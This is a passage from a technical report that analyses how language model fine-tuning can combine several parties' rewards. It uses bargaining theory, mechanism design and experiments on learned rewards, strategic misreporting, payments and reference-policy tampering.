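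Other stepwise bargains can enlarge that advantage. In the previous section, a Nash bargain within a KL limit of 0.109 gave (0.776, 0.382). If the developer makes that policy the new reference and then removes the limit, the Nash outcome is about (0.81, 0.45), compared with (0.797, 0.473) for a single bargain. The limit favoured party 1 in the first stage, and the gains from that stage become part of each party's fallback in the second. The egalitarian solution gives (0.82, 0.42) in one stage or two, because both parties gain equally in each. *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining* (Thomson, 2022) traces the name "step-by-step negotiations", for an axiom requiring this kind of consistency between stages, to Kalai's use of it in 1977.

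The path matters less if each intermediate step moves the disagreement point straight toward the final bargain. *Disagreement point axioms and the egalitarian bargaining solution* (2011) states the axiom that moving the disagreement point toward the solution should not change the solution. The Nash solution satisfies this axiom in the example, where a reference halfway between the tilted one and the Nash outcome gives fallbacks of (0.769, 0.407) and still leads to (0.797, 0.473). A developer can therefore update the reference for technical reasons without redistributing anything, provided each update moves the parties' utilities along the line from their current fallbacks to the solution. A simpler safeguard is to record each party's expected reward under the original reference and always measure gains from those values, even if the KL penalty uses a newer model.

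## Theorems for learned rewards and for parties that act strategically

### Learning each party's reward

The bargains so far require every party's reward function to be known. In practice, a developer has to estimate these functions from comparisons, and the people who supply the comparisons may have reasons to answer untruthfully.

The estimates depend on knowing which party made each comparison. In an example from *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, half the population values three responses at 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other half values them at 0, 0.5 and 1. In the pooled data, every response beats every other half the time, so a single reward model cannot identify the middle response as a compromise. With party labels, one can recover both reward functions from the same comparisons, and the Nash and egalitarian rules then select the middle response.

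The paper assumes that each party's reward is linear in $D$ known features of the prompt and response, such as a pretrained model's internal representation of them, and that the parties' coefficients lie in a common space of only $k$ dimensions. The method can therefore use comparisons from all parties to estimate that space, and needs each party's own comparisons only to estimate its coefficients within it. The method then draws a confidence set around each estimated reward and picks the policy with the highest welfare under the least favourable rewards in those sets. This pessimism keeps the optimiser away from responses whose rewards are uncertain because there is little relevant data.

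With $n$ comparisons from each of $m$ parties, the shortfall from the best achievable welfare is, with probability $1-\delta$, at most a constant times

$$\Lambda\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(k^2+\frac{D\,k^2\log D}{m}+\log\frac{m}{\delta}\right)},$$

where $\Lambda$ is larger when the comparisons cover the optimal policy's features poorly. Four times as many comparisons halve the bound. Estimating each party separately would put $D$ in place of the first two terms. Logarithms aside, sharing therefore pays when both $m$ and $D$ are well above $k^2$. In a simulation with 24 parties in three clusters, the joint method came closer to the best Nash welfare than separate estimation at every sample size. Pooled reward models kept a substantial gap even with 3,000 comparisons per party.

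The benchmark in these theorems is the best policy that gives one fixed response to each prompt. This restriction matters for a bargain measured from the reference because, in the example with responses A, B and C, only a mixture of A and B leaves neither party below the reference. With many prompts, a developer could get a similar mixture by giving A on some prompts and B on others.

### A constant that acts as a disagreement point

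A Nash product needs positive values. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* therefore adds the same constant $C_0$ to every party's reward, and makes it larger than any value that the linear part can take. Comparisons cannot determine this constant. If $v_i$ is the expected value of the linear part for party $i$, the method maximises the product of the terms

$$v_i+C_0 \;=\; v_i-(-C_0).$$

This is a Nash bargaining solution in which every party has a disagreement utility of $-C_0$, lower than any policy could give them. The paper does not describe $C_0$ this way, but it notes that different values of $C_0$ "may induce different welfare-maximizing policies". An example with two responses and linear parts that range from −1 to 1 is enough to show this.

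| Response | Linear part | Product at $C_0=2$ | Product at $C_0=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | (1, −0.8) | 3 × 1.2 = 3.6 | 6 × 4.2 = 25.2 |
| Q | (0, 0) | 2 × 2 = 4 | 5 × 5 = 25 |

The rule selects Q at the smaller constant and P at the larger one, although the parties would make the same comparisons in both cases. As $C_0$ grows, $\log(C_0+v_i)$ approaches $\log C_0+v_i/C_0$, so the Nash rule turns into a plain sum. Setting $C_0$ thus partly decides between Nash and utilitarian welfare. Adding a common constant does not change the utilitarian or egalitarian choice, although the egalitarian rule still depends on all parties having the same zero.

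Now suppose the reference policy is worth (−0.3, −0.2). Q improves on it for both parties, while P leaves party 2 worse off than the reference by 0.6. A Nash bargain measured from the reference therefore selects Q for any value of the constant.

The published bound might not hold if the reference utilities replaced $-C_0$. The geometric mean becomes very sensitive to a party's value as that value approaches zero. $C_0$ keeps all the values away from zero, but gains over the reference can be arbitrarily close to it. A similar theorem for gains would need to assume that every party can gain at least some minimum amount.

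Xiong and Singh come closer to a reference-based zero, because they fix every reward's average under a base policy at the same constant $C$. If the base policy is the reference, each party's reference utility is $C$, so zero lies $C$ below it. But the theory also requires nonnegative rewards, so $C$ must be positive unless the reference gives every party zero utility. A Nash product measured from zero could therefore still leave a party up to $C$ below its reference utility.

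### Average utility from pooled comparisons

Many preference datasets have no party labels. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, studied how much average utility a developer can lose by training on such data. In their model, each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model, with the utilities multiplied by a number $\gamma$. A larger $\gamma$ means more consistent choices. (The paper calls this number β, but this report uses β for the KL coefficient.) The *distortion* of a training method is the best average utility that any policy within the KL limit could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy that the method produces, in the worst case over user populations, reference policies and KL limits. The definition assumes unlimited comparisons. A perfect method would have a distortion of 1.

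No method can guarantee that if each user makes only one comparison. A few people with intense preferences can produce the same win rates as many people with mild ones, because the choice probability flattens out as the difference in utility grows. The lowest distortion that any method can guarantee is

$$\frac{\gamma}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\gamma}}{1-e^{-\gamma}}.$$

If users pick their least preferred response over their most preferred response 1 percent of the time, $\gamma$ is about 4.6 and this bound is 2.34.

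*Nash learning from human feedback* attains this bound for every reference policy and every KL limit. "Nash" here refers to the Nash equilibrium, not the Nash bargaining solution, so the method has no disagreement point and does not multiply the parties' gains. Two policies, both within the KL limit, compete to give the response that users prefer, and training searches for a policy that no such rival can beat more than half the time.

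Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback does worse. Without a KL limit, its distortion is at most the square of the bound above, which is 5.5 at $\gamma=4.6$. With a KL limit, the worst-case distortion grows exponentially in $\gamma$. Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion has no upper bound if the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently.

A three-response example, adapted from their proof, shows how the limit causes the damage. At $\gamma=4.6$, suppose 96 percent of users value $a$ at 0.22, $b$ at 0 and $c$ at 1. The other 4 percent value only $b$, at 1. Nearly all the comparisons are between $c$ and either $a$ or $b$. Then $b$ beats $c$ 4.9 percent of the time and $a$ beats $c$ 4.6 percent of the time, so the fitted reward is higher for $b$ than for $a$. The average utility, however, is 0.21 for $a$ and 0.04 for $b$.

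Without a KL limit this error does no harm, because $c$ has both the highest fitted reward and the highest average utility. But suppose the reference policy produces $a$ and $b$ equally often and $c$ hardly ever. A KL limit of 0.69 lets the trained policy put nearly all its probability on $a$ or on $b$, but not on $c$. Standard training then selects $b$, whose average utility is about a fifth of $a$'s. Nash learning selects $a$, which is preferred to $b$ in 70 percent of comparisons.

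The construction works only if the compared responses come from a very different distribution than the reference policy. Developers often draw the responses from the reference policy itself, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the distortion can be in that case.

A method with low distortion can still leave parties worse off than under the reference, and can even lower average utility. Suppose a fifth of users value response $x$ at 1 and $y$ at 0, while the rest value $x$ at 0 and $y$ at 0.2. At $\gamma=4.6$, $y$ wins 57 percent of comparisons. Starting from a reference that gives each response half the time, both methods shift entirely to $y$ if the KL limit permits. The minority's average utility falls from 0.5 to 0, and the average across all users falls from 0.18 to 0.16. Training on the true sum of the parties' rewards could not have lowered the overall average, so that drop comes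 from pooling the comparisons.

### Groups that set targets

Xiong and Singh let each group specify what would satisfy it, instead of maximising welfare. A group states how much each objective matters to it, how far a strong result on one objective can make up for a weak one on another, and what overall score it requires. These choices define a *target set* of acceptable expected rewards. Under the "consensus" goal, training subtracts the KL penalty from the achieved rewards and minimises the distance from the result to the region where every group's target is met. An alternative goal combines the squared distances to each group's own target set.

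Targets can require that each party get at least its reference utility. If each party is a separate group that cares only about its own reward, and its required score is its reference utility, the consensus region contains exactly the individually rational outcomes. Like any minimum, this requirement does not determine how the parties share the gains above it.

The floor can fail if parties choose their own targets. Suppose party 1 asks for 0.74, its reference utility, and party 2 asks for 0.65. No policy delivers both. If we ignore the KL penalty, the nearest achievable outcome is (0.724, 0.643). Party 1 falls below its reference utility because party 2 asked for more than any policy could give it while keeping party 1 at 0.74.

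Xiong and Singh tested the consensus method on Llama-2-7B with two simulated groups that combined the same two objectives using different formulas. They compared it with training that maximises the lowest of several scores. The consensus method ended nearer to the joint target in seven of ten settings. When harmlessness and humour had equal weights, it ended further away, at a distance of 0.708 compared with 0.429. The method therefore seems workable, though the groups in this test had fixed targets and could not inflate them.

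### Misreported preferences

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) found that answering truthfully is not the best strategy for labellers under several methods designed for diverse preferences, including an early version of the pessimistic welfare method above.

In one of the paper's examples, labeller 1 values response $a$ at 0.5 and $b$ at 0.75, while labeller 2 values them at 0.5 and 0. Response $a$ has the higher total. Labeller 1 then pretends to dislike the feature of $a$ that appeals to labeller 2, which lowers its reported value for $a$ to 0. Now $b$ has the higher total, so labeller 1 gains 0.25 and labeller 2 loses all of its 0.5. In the worst case, a single labeller can bring average welfare close to zero by reporting an extreme preference about a feature that nobody cares about.

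A method is *strategyproof* if no labeller can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with $m$ labellers, any strategyproof method achieves at most $1/m$ of the best possible welfare in the worst case. The proof uses the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, by which a strategyproof rule must either always follow one particular person or always choose between the same two options. Both kinds of rule can produce very bad outcomes for everyone else.

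Their own method leaves labellers a small incentive to lie. For each feature, it takes the median of the labellers' estimated coefficients instead of the mean. A labeller whose coefficient is already above the median cannot raise the median by exaggerating. The possible gain from misreporting shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, and with enough labellers and comparisons the policy approaches the one with the highest average welfare.

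This result assumes that a policy can adjust the average level of each feature independently of the others. The example with A, B and C violates this assumption if the features are the responses themselves, because making one response more likely makes the others less likely. Using the median can also leave a minority with no influence and no guaranteed minimum payoff. If two of three parties agree, for example, every median coefficient is theirs.

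A bargain measured from a fixed reference gives weaker protection. It must give each party at least its reference utility, as measured by that party's own report, so a party with an accurate reward model ends at or above its reference utility even if all the others lie. In an earlier example, party 1 understated the value of B, and party 2's utility fell from 0.473 to 0.377. Party 2 lost most of its gain but stayed above its reference utility of 0.34.

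### Payments for influence

If parties can pay, a developer can make it worthwhile for them to report honestly. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, consider a company that fine-tunes one model for several groups. Each group reports its size and a reward model, and the company maximises the total reported reward, weighted by group size, minus a penalty for diverging from the initial model.

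Without payments, a party usually gains by lying about its rewards. Suppose each party in the running example has weight 1 and β is 0.2, which gives the same policy as weights of one half at β = 0.1. If party 1 claims that the compromise B is worthless to it, its true expected reward rises from 0.718 to 0.747, while party 2's falls from 0.542 to 0.274.

The remedy is an extension of the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payment from auction theory. With weights of 1 and the trained policy $\pi^*$, party $i$ pays

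$$\max_\pi\Big[\sum_{j\ne i}u_j(\pi)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big]-\Big[\sum_{j\ne i}u_j(\pi^*)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big].$$

This is the loss that party $i$'s presence imposes on the rest of the objective. Party $i$ cannot affect the first bracket. The payment subtracts the second bracket, and party $i$'s reward plus that bracket is the whole penalised total. Party $i$ therefore does best when the company maximises the true total, so it reports truthfully. In the example, party 1's false claim would raise its payment from 0.275 to 0.466 and lower its reward net of payment from 0.443 to 0.282.

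Sun and colleagues also prove individual rationality, in the sense that an honest party's reward minus its payment is never negative. Their reward models never give negative scores, so this guarantees the party no more than it would get from a model that always gave it worthless responses. Although the paper does not state it, the payment formula also implies that an honest party's reward minus its payment is at least the reward it would get from the model trained without that party. Even that can be far less than the party would get from the initial model.

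| | Reference | Model trained without the party | Shared model before payment | Payment | After payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party 1 | 0.740 | 0.142 | 0.718 | 0.275 | 0.443 |
| Party 2 | 0.340 | 0.050 | 0.542 | 0.290 | 0.252 |

Both parties end up worse off than under the reference policy. Each would take part only if refusing meant the company would train the model for the other party alone.

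A change to the formula moves the floor to the reference. In place of the first bracket, use the other parties' total utility under the reference policy. Party $i$ still cannot affect this term through its report, so honesty remains optimal. Party 1 now receives 0.107, party 2 pays 0.117, and they end at 0.825 and 0.425, each 0.085 above the reference. The company's balance is

$$\beta\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\text{ref}})-(m-1)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi^*)\big].$$

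With two parties it keeps about 0.01 here. With many parties the second term usually dominates, and the company has to subsidise the agreement. The company cannot avoid this by changing the formula. Sun and colleagues prove that with a KL penalty, any truthful rule that never pays a party must charge at least as much as their rule does. Charges that high leave both parties in the example worse off than under the reference policy.

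Experiments on Llama-2-7B tested the original payments with pairs of reward models, such as harmlessness and humour. Simulated groups overstated their size or exaggerated their differences from the other group. Both tactics gave a group a model it valued more, and the payments removed the advantage. To save computation, the model was chosen from a limited set of merged models. Computing the exact payments requires one more training run per party, although a company can approximate them with saved checkpoints or shortened runs.

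The payments require an objective that adds up the parties' rewards. Sun and colleagues note that the payments do not work for Nash welfare or for maximising the lowest reward, so a developer cannot simply use them with a bargaining solution.

### Parties that pay the model

*Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the economic concept of *common agency*, in which several parties, called principals, each offer incentives to one agent. Here the principals are alignment objectives such as helpfulness and harmlessness, the agent is a frozen language model, and the incentives are numbers added to the scores of candidate tokens. The model responds with the usual KL-regularised policy, with the sum of the incentives in place of the reward.

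Each principal chooses its payments to maximise the value it gets minus what it pays, and it cannot pay more for a response than the response is worth to it. The game has a unique equilibrium policy.

This game also has an individual rationality condition, but it protects the language model rather than the parties. The total payment must compensate the model for the KL penalty of leaving the base policy. Because payments cannot be negative, the model's best response always meets this condition. The game does not prevent an objective from scoring worse than under the base policy.

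In equilibrium, principals pay less than a response is worth to them, because each benefits from what the others pay. The best-response conditions imply that each principal keeps a fixed amount of value and pays only the excess. In the running example at β = 0.2, with weights of 1, party 1 keeps up to 0.564 and party 2 keeps up to 0.409. Only one of these amounts is deducted from the payments for a response that one party likes, but both are deducted for the compromise B. The equilibrium produces A 49 percent of the time, B 16 percent and C 35 percent. Training on the sum at the same β produces B 65 percent of the time.

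The parties therefore get 0.599 and 0.464 before subtracting their payments, compared with 0.718 and 0.542 from the sum. Party 1 would have been better off with the reference. In this case competition for influence hurts both parties, mostly because the compromise gets too little support.

Chen and colleagues describe the equilibrium as the maximum of a single objective, which combines the weighted total of the rewards, a KL penalty and a penalty for making any response much rarer than in the base policy. Their theorem multiplies both penalties by the number of principals, but the factor on the KL term does not follow from the game as they define it. Suppose two principals both value the first of two responses at 1 and the second at 0, the base policy gives each response half the time, and β is 0.1. Solving the game directly gives the first response 88.8 percent of the time, while the printed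 objective gives it 87.6 percent of the time. Multiplying only the second penalty by the number of principals gives the correct figure.

The method still performed well in experiments. On 1,000 prompts that tested helpfulness and harmlessness with Alpaca-7B, an open model, it achieved a hypervolume of 261, compared with 114 for the best of three other methods. Hypervolume measures the range of trade-offs that a method's results cover or improve on. With the larger Alpaca-65B, the figures were 356 and 262. On a task with three objectives, the method's overall advantage was slight (7.26 compared with 7.17), and it did worse on the trade-off between harmlessness and humour.

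These scores do not show that strategic payment is a fair way to combine interests. The principals were reward models with weights set by the experimenters, and the tests compared average scores, not how each party fared relative to the base model. The decoder also always chose the most likely token, so the equilibrium probabilities affected the output only by determining which token ranked first.

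### Threats against the fallback

The strategies so far do not change the reference policy. In 1953 Nash extended his bargaining model to parties who can choose what happens if talks fail. Each party first commits to a threat, the two threats determine the disagreement point, and the Nash solution then divides the gains. Neither party wants to carry out its threat, but a party improves its share by making a threat that would hurt the other party more than itself.

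Parties can influence a reference policy by writing fine-tuning examples, publishing text that enters the pretraining data, or rating the responses of a deployed model. Suppose party 1 supplies 60 percent of the fine-tuning examples, party 2 supplies 20 percent, and the developer supplies the remaining 20 percent, all examples of B. If both parties submit examples of their favourite responses, they produce the usual tilted reference. But party 1 could instead submit examples of a hostile response H, worth 0.9 to itself and −1 to party 2. Party 2 could likewise submit examples of K, worth 0.9 to itself and −1 to party 1. The table gives the Nash outcome for each combination.

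| | Party 2 submits C | Party 2 submits K |
|---|---|---|
| **Party 1 submits A** | (0.80, 0.47) | (0.70, 0.70) |
| **Party 1 submits H** | (0.90, 0.24) | (0.80, 0.47) |

Each party does better with the hostile examples whatever the other does. When party 1 switches from A to H, its own fallback drops by 0.06, but party 2's drops by 0.60. On this part of the frontier, party 1 loses half as much as its own fallback drops and gains about a fifth as much as party 2's drops, for a net gain of 0.10. The threat also helps the party that makes it under the Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions. It helps most under the egalitarian solution, where the outcome is (0.98, 0.04).

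If both parties submit hostile examples, the threats nearly cancel and the agreed policy barely changes, but the reference falls from (0.74, 0.34) to (0.48, −0.28). The lower reference matters if a KL limit prevents the developer from moving to the agreed policy, which gives A a third of the time and B two thirds. If the hostile reference gives A only once in a thousand responses, the agreed policy lies at a divergence of about 2.7, compared with 0.62 from the original reference. With a limit below 2.7, the released model would still sometimes give the responses that the parties submitted as threats.

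### Guarantees when parties can influence the reference

The floor still holds formally, since every bargaining solution leaves an honest party at or above its utility under the reference that the developer ends up using. But when only party 1 submits hostile examples, party 2 receives 0.24, which is above its new fallback of −0.26 but below the 0.34 it had under the original reference.

The bound on distortion for Nash learning holds for any reference, including a sabotaged one. But its benchmark is the best policy within the KL limit, so a worse reference can lower both the benchmark and the result. The welfare objective in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* does not include the reference, so sabotaging the reference does not affect the paper's statistical bound. For the same reason, the bound does not guarantee that each party does at least as well as it would under the reference.

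Sun and colleagues' payments keep reports of rewards truthful for every initial model, as long as the parties cannot change that model. The modified payments that protect the reference position give parties a new incentive to tamper with it. Each party's payment includes the other parties' utility under the reference, so a party pays one unit less for each unit by which it lowers that utility.

The safeguard from the previous section, which always measures gains from the original reference, removes the incentive if the developer trained that reference before anyone knew it would serve as the fallback. This works for one bargain, but if the parties expect each released model to become the fallback for the next negotiation, they have a reason to influence the current model even when they are content with the current agreement.

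## Training experiments that compare ways of combining rewards

The results so far describe policies that maximise their objective exactly. In practice, training uses noisy estimates and a single set of parameters for every prompt, so a party's reward can end up below its level under the reference policy even if the exact solution would prevent this. Experiments can show whether this happens if they measure each party's reward before and after training.

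### A baseline predictor as the fallback

The closest direct test involves training income predictors, not language models. In *Maximin Relative Improvement*, several groups share one predictor, and a group's utility is minus its *risk*, the average size of the prediction errors for that group. The disagreement point is the list of the groups' utilities under a baseline that predicts the average income for everyone. Each group's ideal is the predictor that fits it best. The proposed rule maximizes the smallest share of possible improvement that any group receives, where a group's share is zero at the baseline and one at its ideal. This setup also gives a bargaining counterpart for each of three older fairness criteria.

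| Criterion | What it does | Bargaining solution |
|---|---|---|
| Relative improvement | maximises the smallest share of possible improvement | Kalai-Smorodinsky |
| Maximin explained variance | maximises the smallest improvement over the baseline | Egalitarian |
| Group distributionally robust optimisation | minimises the largest risk | Worst-off rule on raw utilities |
| Minimax regret | minimises the largest shortfall from a group's own best predictor | Equal loss |

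Only the first two rules use the baseline, which matters for the paper's no-harm theorem. If the baseline predictor is among those the developer can choose, the relative improvement rule leaves no group with a higher risk than under the baseline. This is because the baseline gives every group a share of zero, so the largest attainable minimum share cannot be negative. The same argument covers the egalitarian rule.

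A language model meets the theorem's condition when training starts from the reference policy, because leaving the model unchanged is then an option. The condition can fail if a developer replaces a deployed model with a smaller one, since the smaller model may be unable to give every party at least their fallback.

Minimax regret can leave a group worse off than the baseline. In the North Dakota example from an earlier section, it gave non-white workers 82 percent of their possible improvement and white workers −74 percent, where a negative number means a loss relative to the baseline. White workers had only about a tenth as much to gain. If we set the possible improvement of non-white workers to 1, the shortfalls from each group's ideal were nearly equal, as intended, at 0.18 for non-white workers and about 0.17 for white workers.

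In North Dakota, with education as the feature and men and women as the groups, minimax regret gave women 58 percent of their possible improvement but made men worse off by 28 percent of theirs. In Hawaii, with age as the feature, neither group lost, but white workers received 78 percent of their possible improvement and non-white workers 24 percent. Across 400 combinations of state, grouping and feature, one group could gain more than twice as much as the other in 26 percent of cases. The conditions for this kind of harm are therefore common, at least in regressions with two groups and one feature.

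The paper also says that the baseline should generally not be a predictor that already embodies a compromise, such as one fitted to everyone's pooled data. A group satisfied with the compromise would have no reason to bargain, and the distance from the baseline to a group's ideal would no longer measure everything the predictor could do for that group. This restriction is awkward for language models because developers usually fit supervised fine-tuned models to pooled examples, which makes them close to such a compromise.

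The first objection has limited force here because fine-tuning on examples does not maximise the parties' rewards. It usually leaves room for improvements that would benefit everyone, and a party has a reason to bargain as long as it can gain. The second objection is more serious for the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which divides each party's gain by the largest gain that party could make over the reference policy. If fine-tuning has already served a party well, that largest gain is small, so even a slight improvement counts as a large share of it.

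### Bargaining over gradients

Language model experiments that use the Nash solution have mostly applied it to *gradients*. An objective's gradient is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises that objective fastest. At each training step, Nash-MTL, the method of Navon and colleagues, looks for a small update $\Delta$ that maximises

$$\sum_i \log\big(\nabla u_i\cdot\Delta\big),$$

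where each term in brackets is the improvement that the gradient predicts for one objective. The fallback is to make no update.

With two objectives, each gradient's weight is inversely proportional to its length, so if one gradient is three times as long as the other, it gets a third of the other's weight. The combined update points halfway between the two directions and should improve both objectives unless the gradients are exactly opposed.

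That prediction holds for very small steps and exact gradients, but a developer has to estimate the gradients from a batch of sampled responses. If estimation error lowers a party's reward by 0.001 per step, the drop adds up to 0.1 over a hundred steps. Later steps don't reverse it, because each new bargain starts from the current parameters.

When the parties bargain over final expected rewards, the objective still measures each party's gain from the original reference policy. Suppose a party's expected reward starts at 0.48 under the reference policy and has risen to 0.55. Its gain is 0.07, so its Nash weight, the reciprocal of the gain, is about 14. If its reward slips back to 0.50, its weight rises to 50 and training shifts back toward raising its reward. Under Nash-MTL, the weight depends only on the current gradients, so it might not change.

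### Nash-MTL and other weighting methods

Lu and Jiang, whose covariance result appeared in an earlier section, tested nine published ways of combining objectives, including Nash-MTL, and their own method, COVER. They trained open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics, coding, summarisation, safety and instruction following. The "parties" were two or three objectives per task, and almost all the rewards were fixed rules. In mathematics, for example, a response earned separate rewards for a correct answer, a clear step-by-step layout and being shorter than the average training response so far. They used REINFORCE++ for most runs and repeated the mathematics runs with GRPO.

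The study defines *interference* as one objective falling well below its own peak while another improves. This happened in 19 of 30 mathematics runs with REINFORCE++ and in 21 of 30 with GRPO. An objective can fall from its peak and still end above the reference. With equal weights, the accuracy of the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 0.02 to a peak of 0.50 and ended at 0.36.

The instruction-tuned version of the same model started with an accuracy of 0.48. Under every method except one that barely changed the model, accuracy first rose to between 0.53 and 0.58, then fell to between 0.38 and 0.46. Nash-MTL was one of these methods, so applying a bargaining rule at every step did not prevent accuracy from ending below the reference.

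This evidence is weaker than the uniform pattern suggests. The test set has only 100 problems, so a single accuracy estimate has a standard error of about 0.05. Each method had one run, and all of them share the same starting estimate, so if that estimate was too high by chance, every method would look harmful. The losses on larger models are harder to dismiss as noise. Accuracy fell from 0.74 to 0.51 on Ministral-8B and from 0.50 to 0.38 on Llama-3.1-8B, though neither run used Nash-MTL. On Qwen3-1.7B, Nash-MTL improved all three objectives, while accuracy under equal weights fell 0.20 from its peak.

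In the instruction-following experiment, each method can be compared with the starting model. The "helpfulness" reward is just a word count, capped at 150 words, and the other main reward is the share of explicit instructions that the response obeys. The published final scores and changes imply that the model started at about 0.76 on the first reward and 0.50 on the second. The table gives averages over three runs, with the change from the start in brackets.

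| Method | Helpfulness | Instructions obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.72 (−0.04) | 0.69 (+0.19) |
| Nash-MTL | 0.63 (−0.13) | 0.67 (+0.17) |
| MGDA | 1.00 (+0.24) | 0.54 (+0.04) |
| GradNorm | 0.92 (+0.16) | 0.68 (+0.17) |
| FAMO | 1.00 (+0.24) | 0.49 (−0.02) |
| Lagrangian | 0.74 (−0.02) | 0.76 (+0.25) |
| COVER | 0.73 (−0.03) | 0.71 (+0.21) |

MGDA, GradNorm and FAMO also adjust the weights during training, using the objectives' gradients or their rates of progress. Only MGDA and GradNorm improved on the starting model's average scores for both helpfulness and obeying instructions. Lu and Jiang describe MGDA as raising helpfulness but making the model worse at obeying instructions, which is true relative to most other methods, though MGDA slightly improved both scores relative to the starting model. For Nash-MTL, the standard deviation of helpfulness across runs was 0.31, so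 the average drop of 0.13 is weak evidence of how another run would turn out.

The Lagrangian method maximised the share of instructions obeyed, with explicit floors of 0.70 for helpfulness and 0.85 for conciseness. Conciseness missed its floor, ending at 0.58. Helpfulness met its floor but still fell slightly, which was possible because the floor was below the starting score. A developer who wants to protect a party therefore has to set the floor at that party's reference reward and check after training that it was met.

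The table leaves out conciseness because its reward compares responses with an average that changes during training. Before training there is no average, so every response scores 1, and the score can only stay there or fall. In the mathematics runs with equal weights, average length dropped from 989 tokens to 113, yet the conciseness score fell from 1 to 0.97. A party's gain over the reference makes sense only if the same reward function scores both policies.

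The experiments also show a limit of the covariance formula. On a coding dataset, training with equal weights reduced the share of programs that passed their tests from 0.565 to 0.424. On a summarisation dataset, coverage of the reference summary fell from 0.241 to 0.054 as summaries shrank to about four tokens. Both rewards fell even though their average covariance with the weighted sum was positive. According to Lu and Jiang, the covariance predicts only the next small step, so it cannot replace measuring each party's reward at the end.

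COVER raises an objective's weight whenever its covariance with the training signal falls below a target. It reduced the loss on the coding task from 0.141 to 0.090 but did not prevent the collapse in summarisation. Because the target is a covariance rather than a starting score, COVER does not enforce individual rationality.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution requires an estimate of each party's ideal payoff, the most that party could get, and even a separate training run for each party may underestimate it. The Qwen2.5-1.5B base model reached a clarity score of 0.948 when trained for clarity alone, but 0.992 when trained with equal weights on all three objectives. Clarity started at 0.03, so its gain with equal weights was 105 percent of its supposed maximum, while the gain in accuracy was 66 percent of its maximum.

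### Letting one objective give way

Most gradient methods avoid updates that hurt any objective. *Beyond Compromise* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that this restriction leaves training stuck at poor compromises, and that training should sometimes allow a temporary loss on one objective to improve the others. The paper treats the objectives as players in a cooperative game, but the game has no disagreement point.

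Their method, Pareto-Lenient Consensus, works on each token's *advantage*, which measures how much better or worse the token is for an objective than expected. If a token is bad for one objective and the weighted advantages of the others add up to a surplus $S\ge 0$, the method multiplies the objecting advantage by

$$\frac{2}{1+e^{S/\tau}}.$$

A larger surplus or a smaller $\tau$ makes the objection count for less. Suppose two equally weighted objectives have advantages of +0.5 and −0.9. The ordinary weighted sum is −0.2, so training would make the token less likely. With $\tau=0.05$, the objection counts for almost nothing, the sum becomes +0.25, and training makes the token more likely. The multiplier depends on how much the others gain, whether or not that exceeds the objecting party's loss.

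In the example with responses A, B and C, this favours the wrong compromise at the start of training. If we treat each whole response as one action and measure advantages from the reference, the masked scores at $\tau=0.05$ are 0.13 for A, 0.18 for B and 0.33 for C. C scores highest although it gives party 1 nothing. A small policy update using these scores lowers party 1's expected reward about nineteen times as fast as an update using the equal sum, but raises party 2's only about twice as fast.

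Under assumptions that include a vanishing surplus, Tan and colleagues prove that the method settles at a point where no such sacrifice would help the others much. Their definition of that point does not include the starting utilities, so an objective may never recover a loss that was meant to be temporary.

They fine-tuned Llama models with about 1 and 8 billion parameters, then used public reward models to train them on two or three objectives from helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. The table gives the larger model's reward scores on a dataset of 160,000 conversations. The paper's labels for the two single-objective models appear to be swapped, so the table here labels those models according to their scores.

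| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness alone | 1.91 | −1.23 |
| Harmlessness alone | −0.35 | 1.12 |
| Parameters averaged across separate models | −0.68 | −0.09 |
| GAPO (gradient balancing) | 1.72 | −0.33 |
| RiC (target rewards in the prompt) | 1.42 | −0.10 |
| Pareto-Lenient Consensus | 1.93 | 0.18 |

The new method did better on both objectives than the three other ways of combining them. A separate language model, acting as judge, also gave it the highest average score. But the comparison leaves out the fine-tuned model that training started from, so we can't tell whether the score on either objective fell below where it began.

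As a substitute fallback for each objective, we can use its score when the model trains only for the other one, and as its ideal, its score when the model trains for it alone. Pareto-Lenient Consensus then gives helpfulness 101 percent of the gain from fallback to ideal and harmlessness 60 percent. GAPO gives them 92 and 38 percent, and RiC 78 and 48 percent. The rule used to judge an experiment can change its ranking of methods. The plain average of the two scores puts GAPO slightly ahead of RiC, while the Nash product and the smallest share both put RiC ahead.

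The technical setting $\tau$ also changed which objective benefited more. In one test, $\tau=0.01$ gave scores of 0.97 for humour and 1.71 for helpfulness, while $\tau=0.05$ gave 1.69 and 0.83. The total changed much less, from 2.68 to 2.52. A developer who tunes $\tau$ for the best total could therefore shift most of the benefit from one group to another without intending to.

### Average, minimum and adaptive weights

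In *APPA*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026) used parties that resemble real groups. One dataset contains survey answers from different countries, and the other contains answers from demographic groups within the United States. A language model either predicted how a group's answers would be distributed across the options or ranked the options. Each group's reward measured how closely the output matched that group's own answers. The models were Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-0.6B. Groups kept their data private and sent only rewards to a central server, an arrangement called *federated* training.

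The server combined the rewards using their average, their minimum or the new adaptive rule. The adaptive rule gives more weight to groups with lower scores in recent training. For example, a group with a running score of 0.6 gets about seven times the weight of a group at 0.8. The adaptive rule improved the worst-off group's score by up to 28 percent compared with averaging, and usually kept a higher overall score than the minimum rule.

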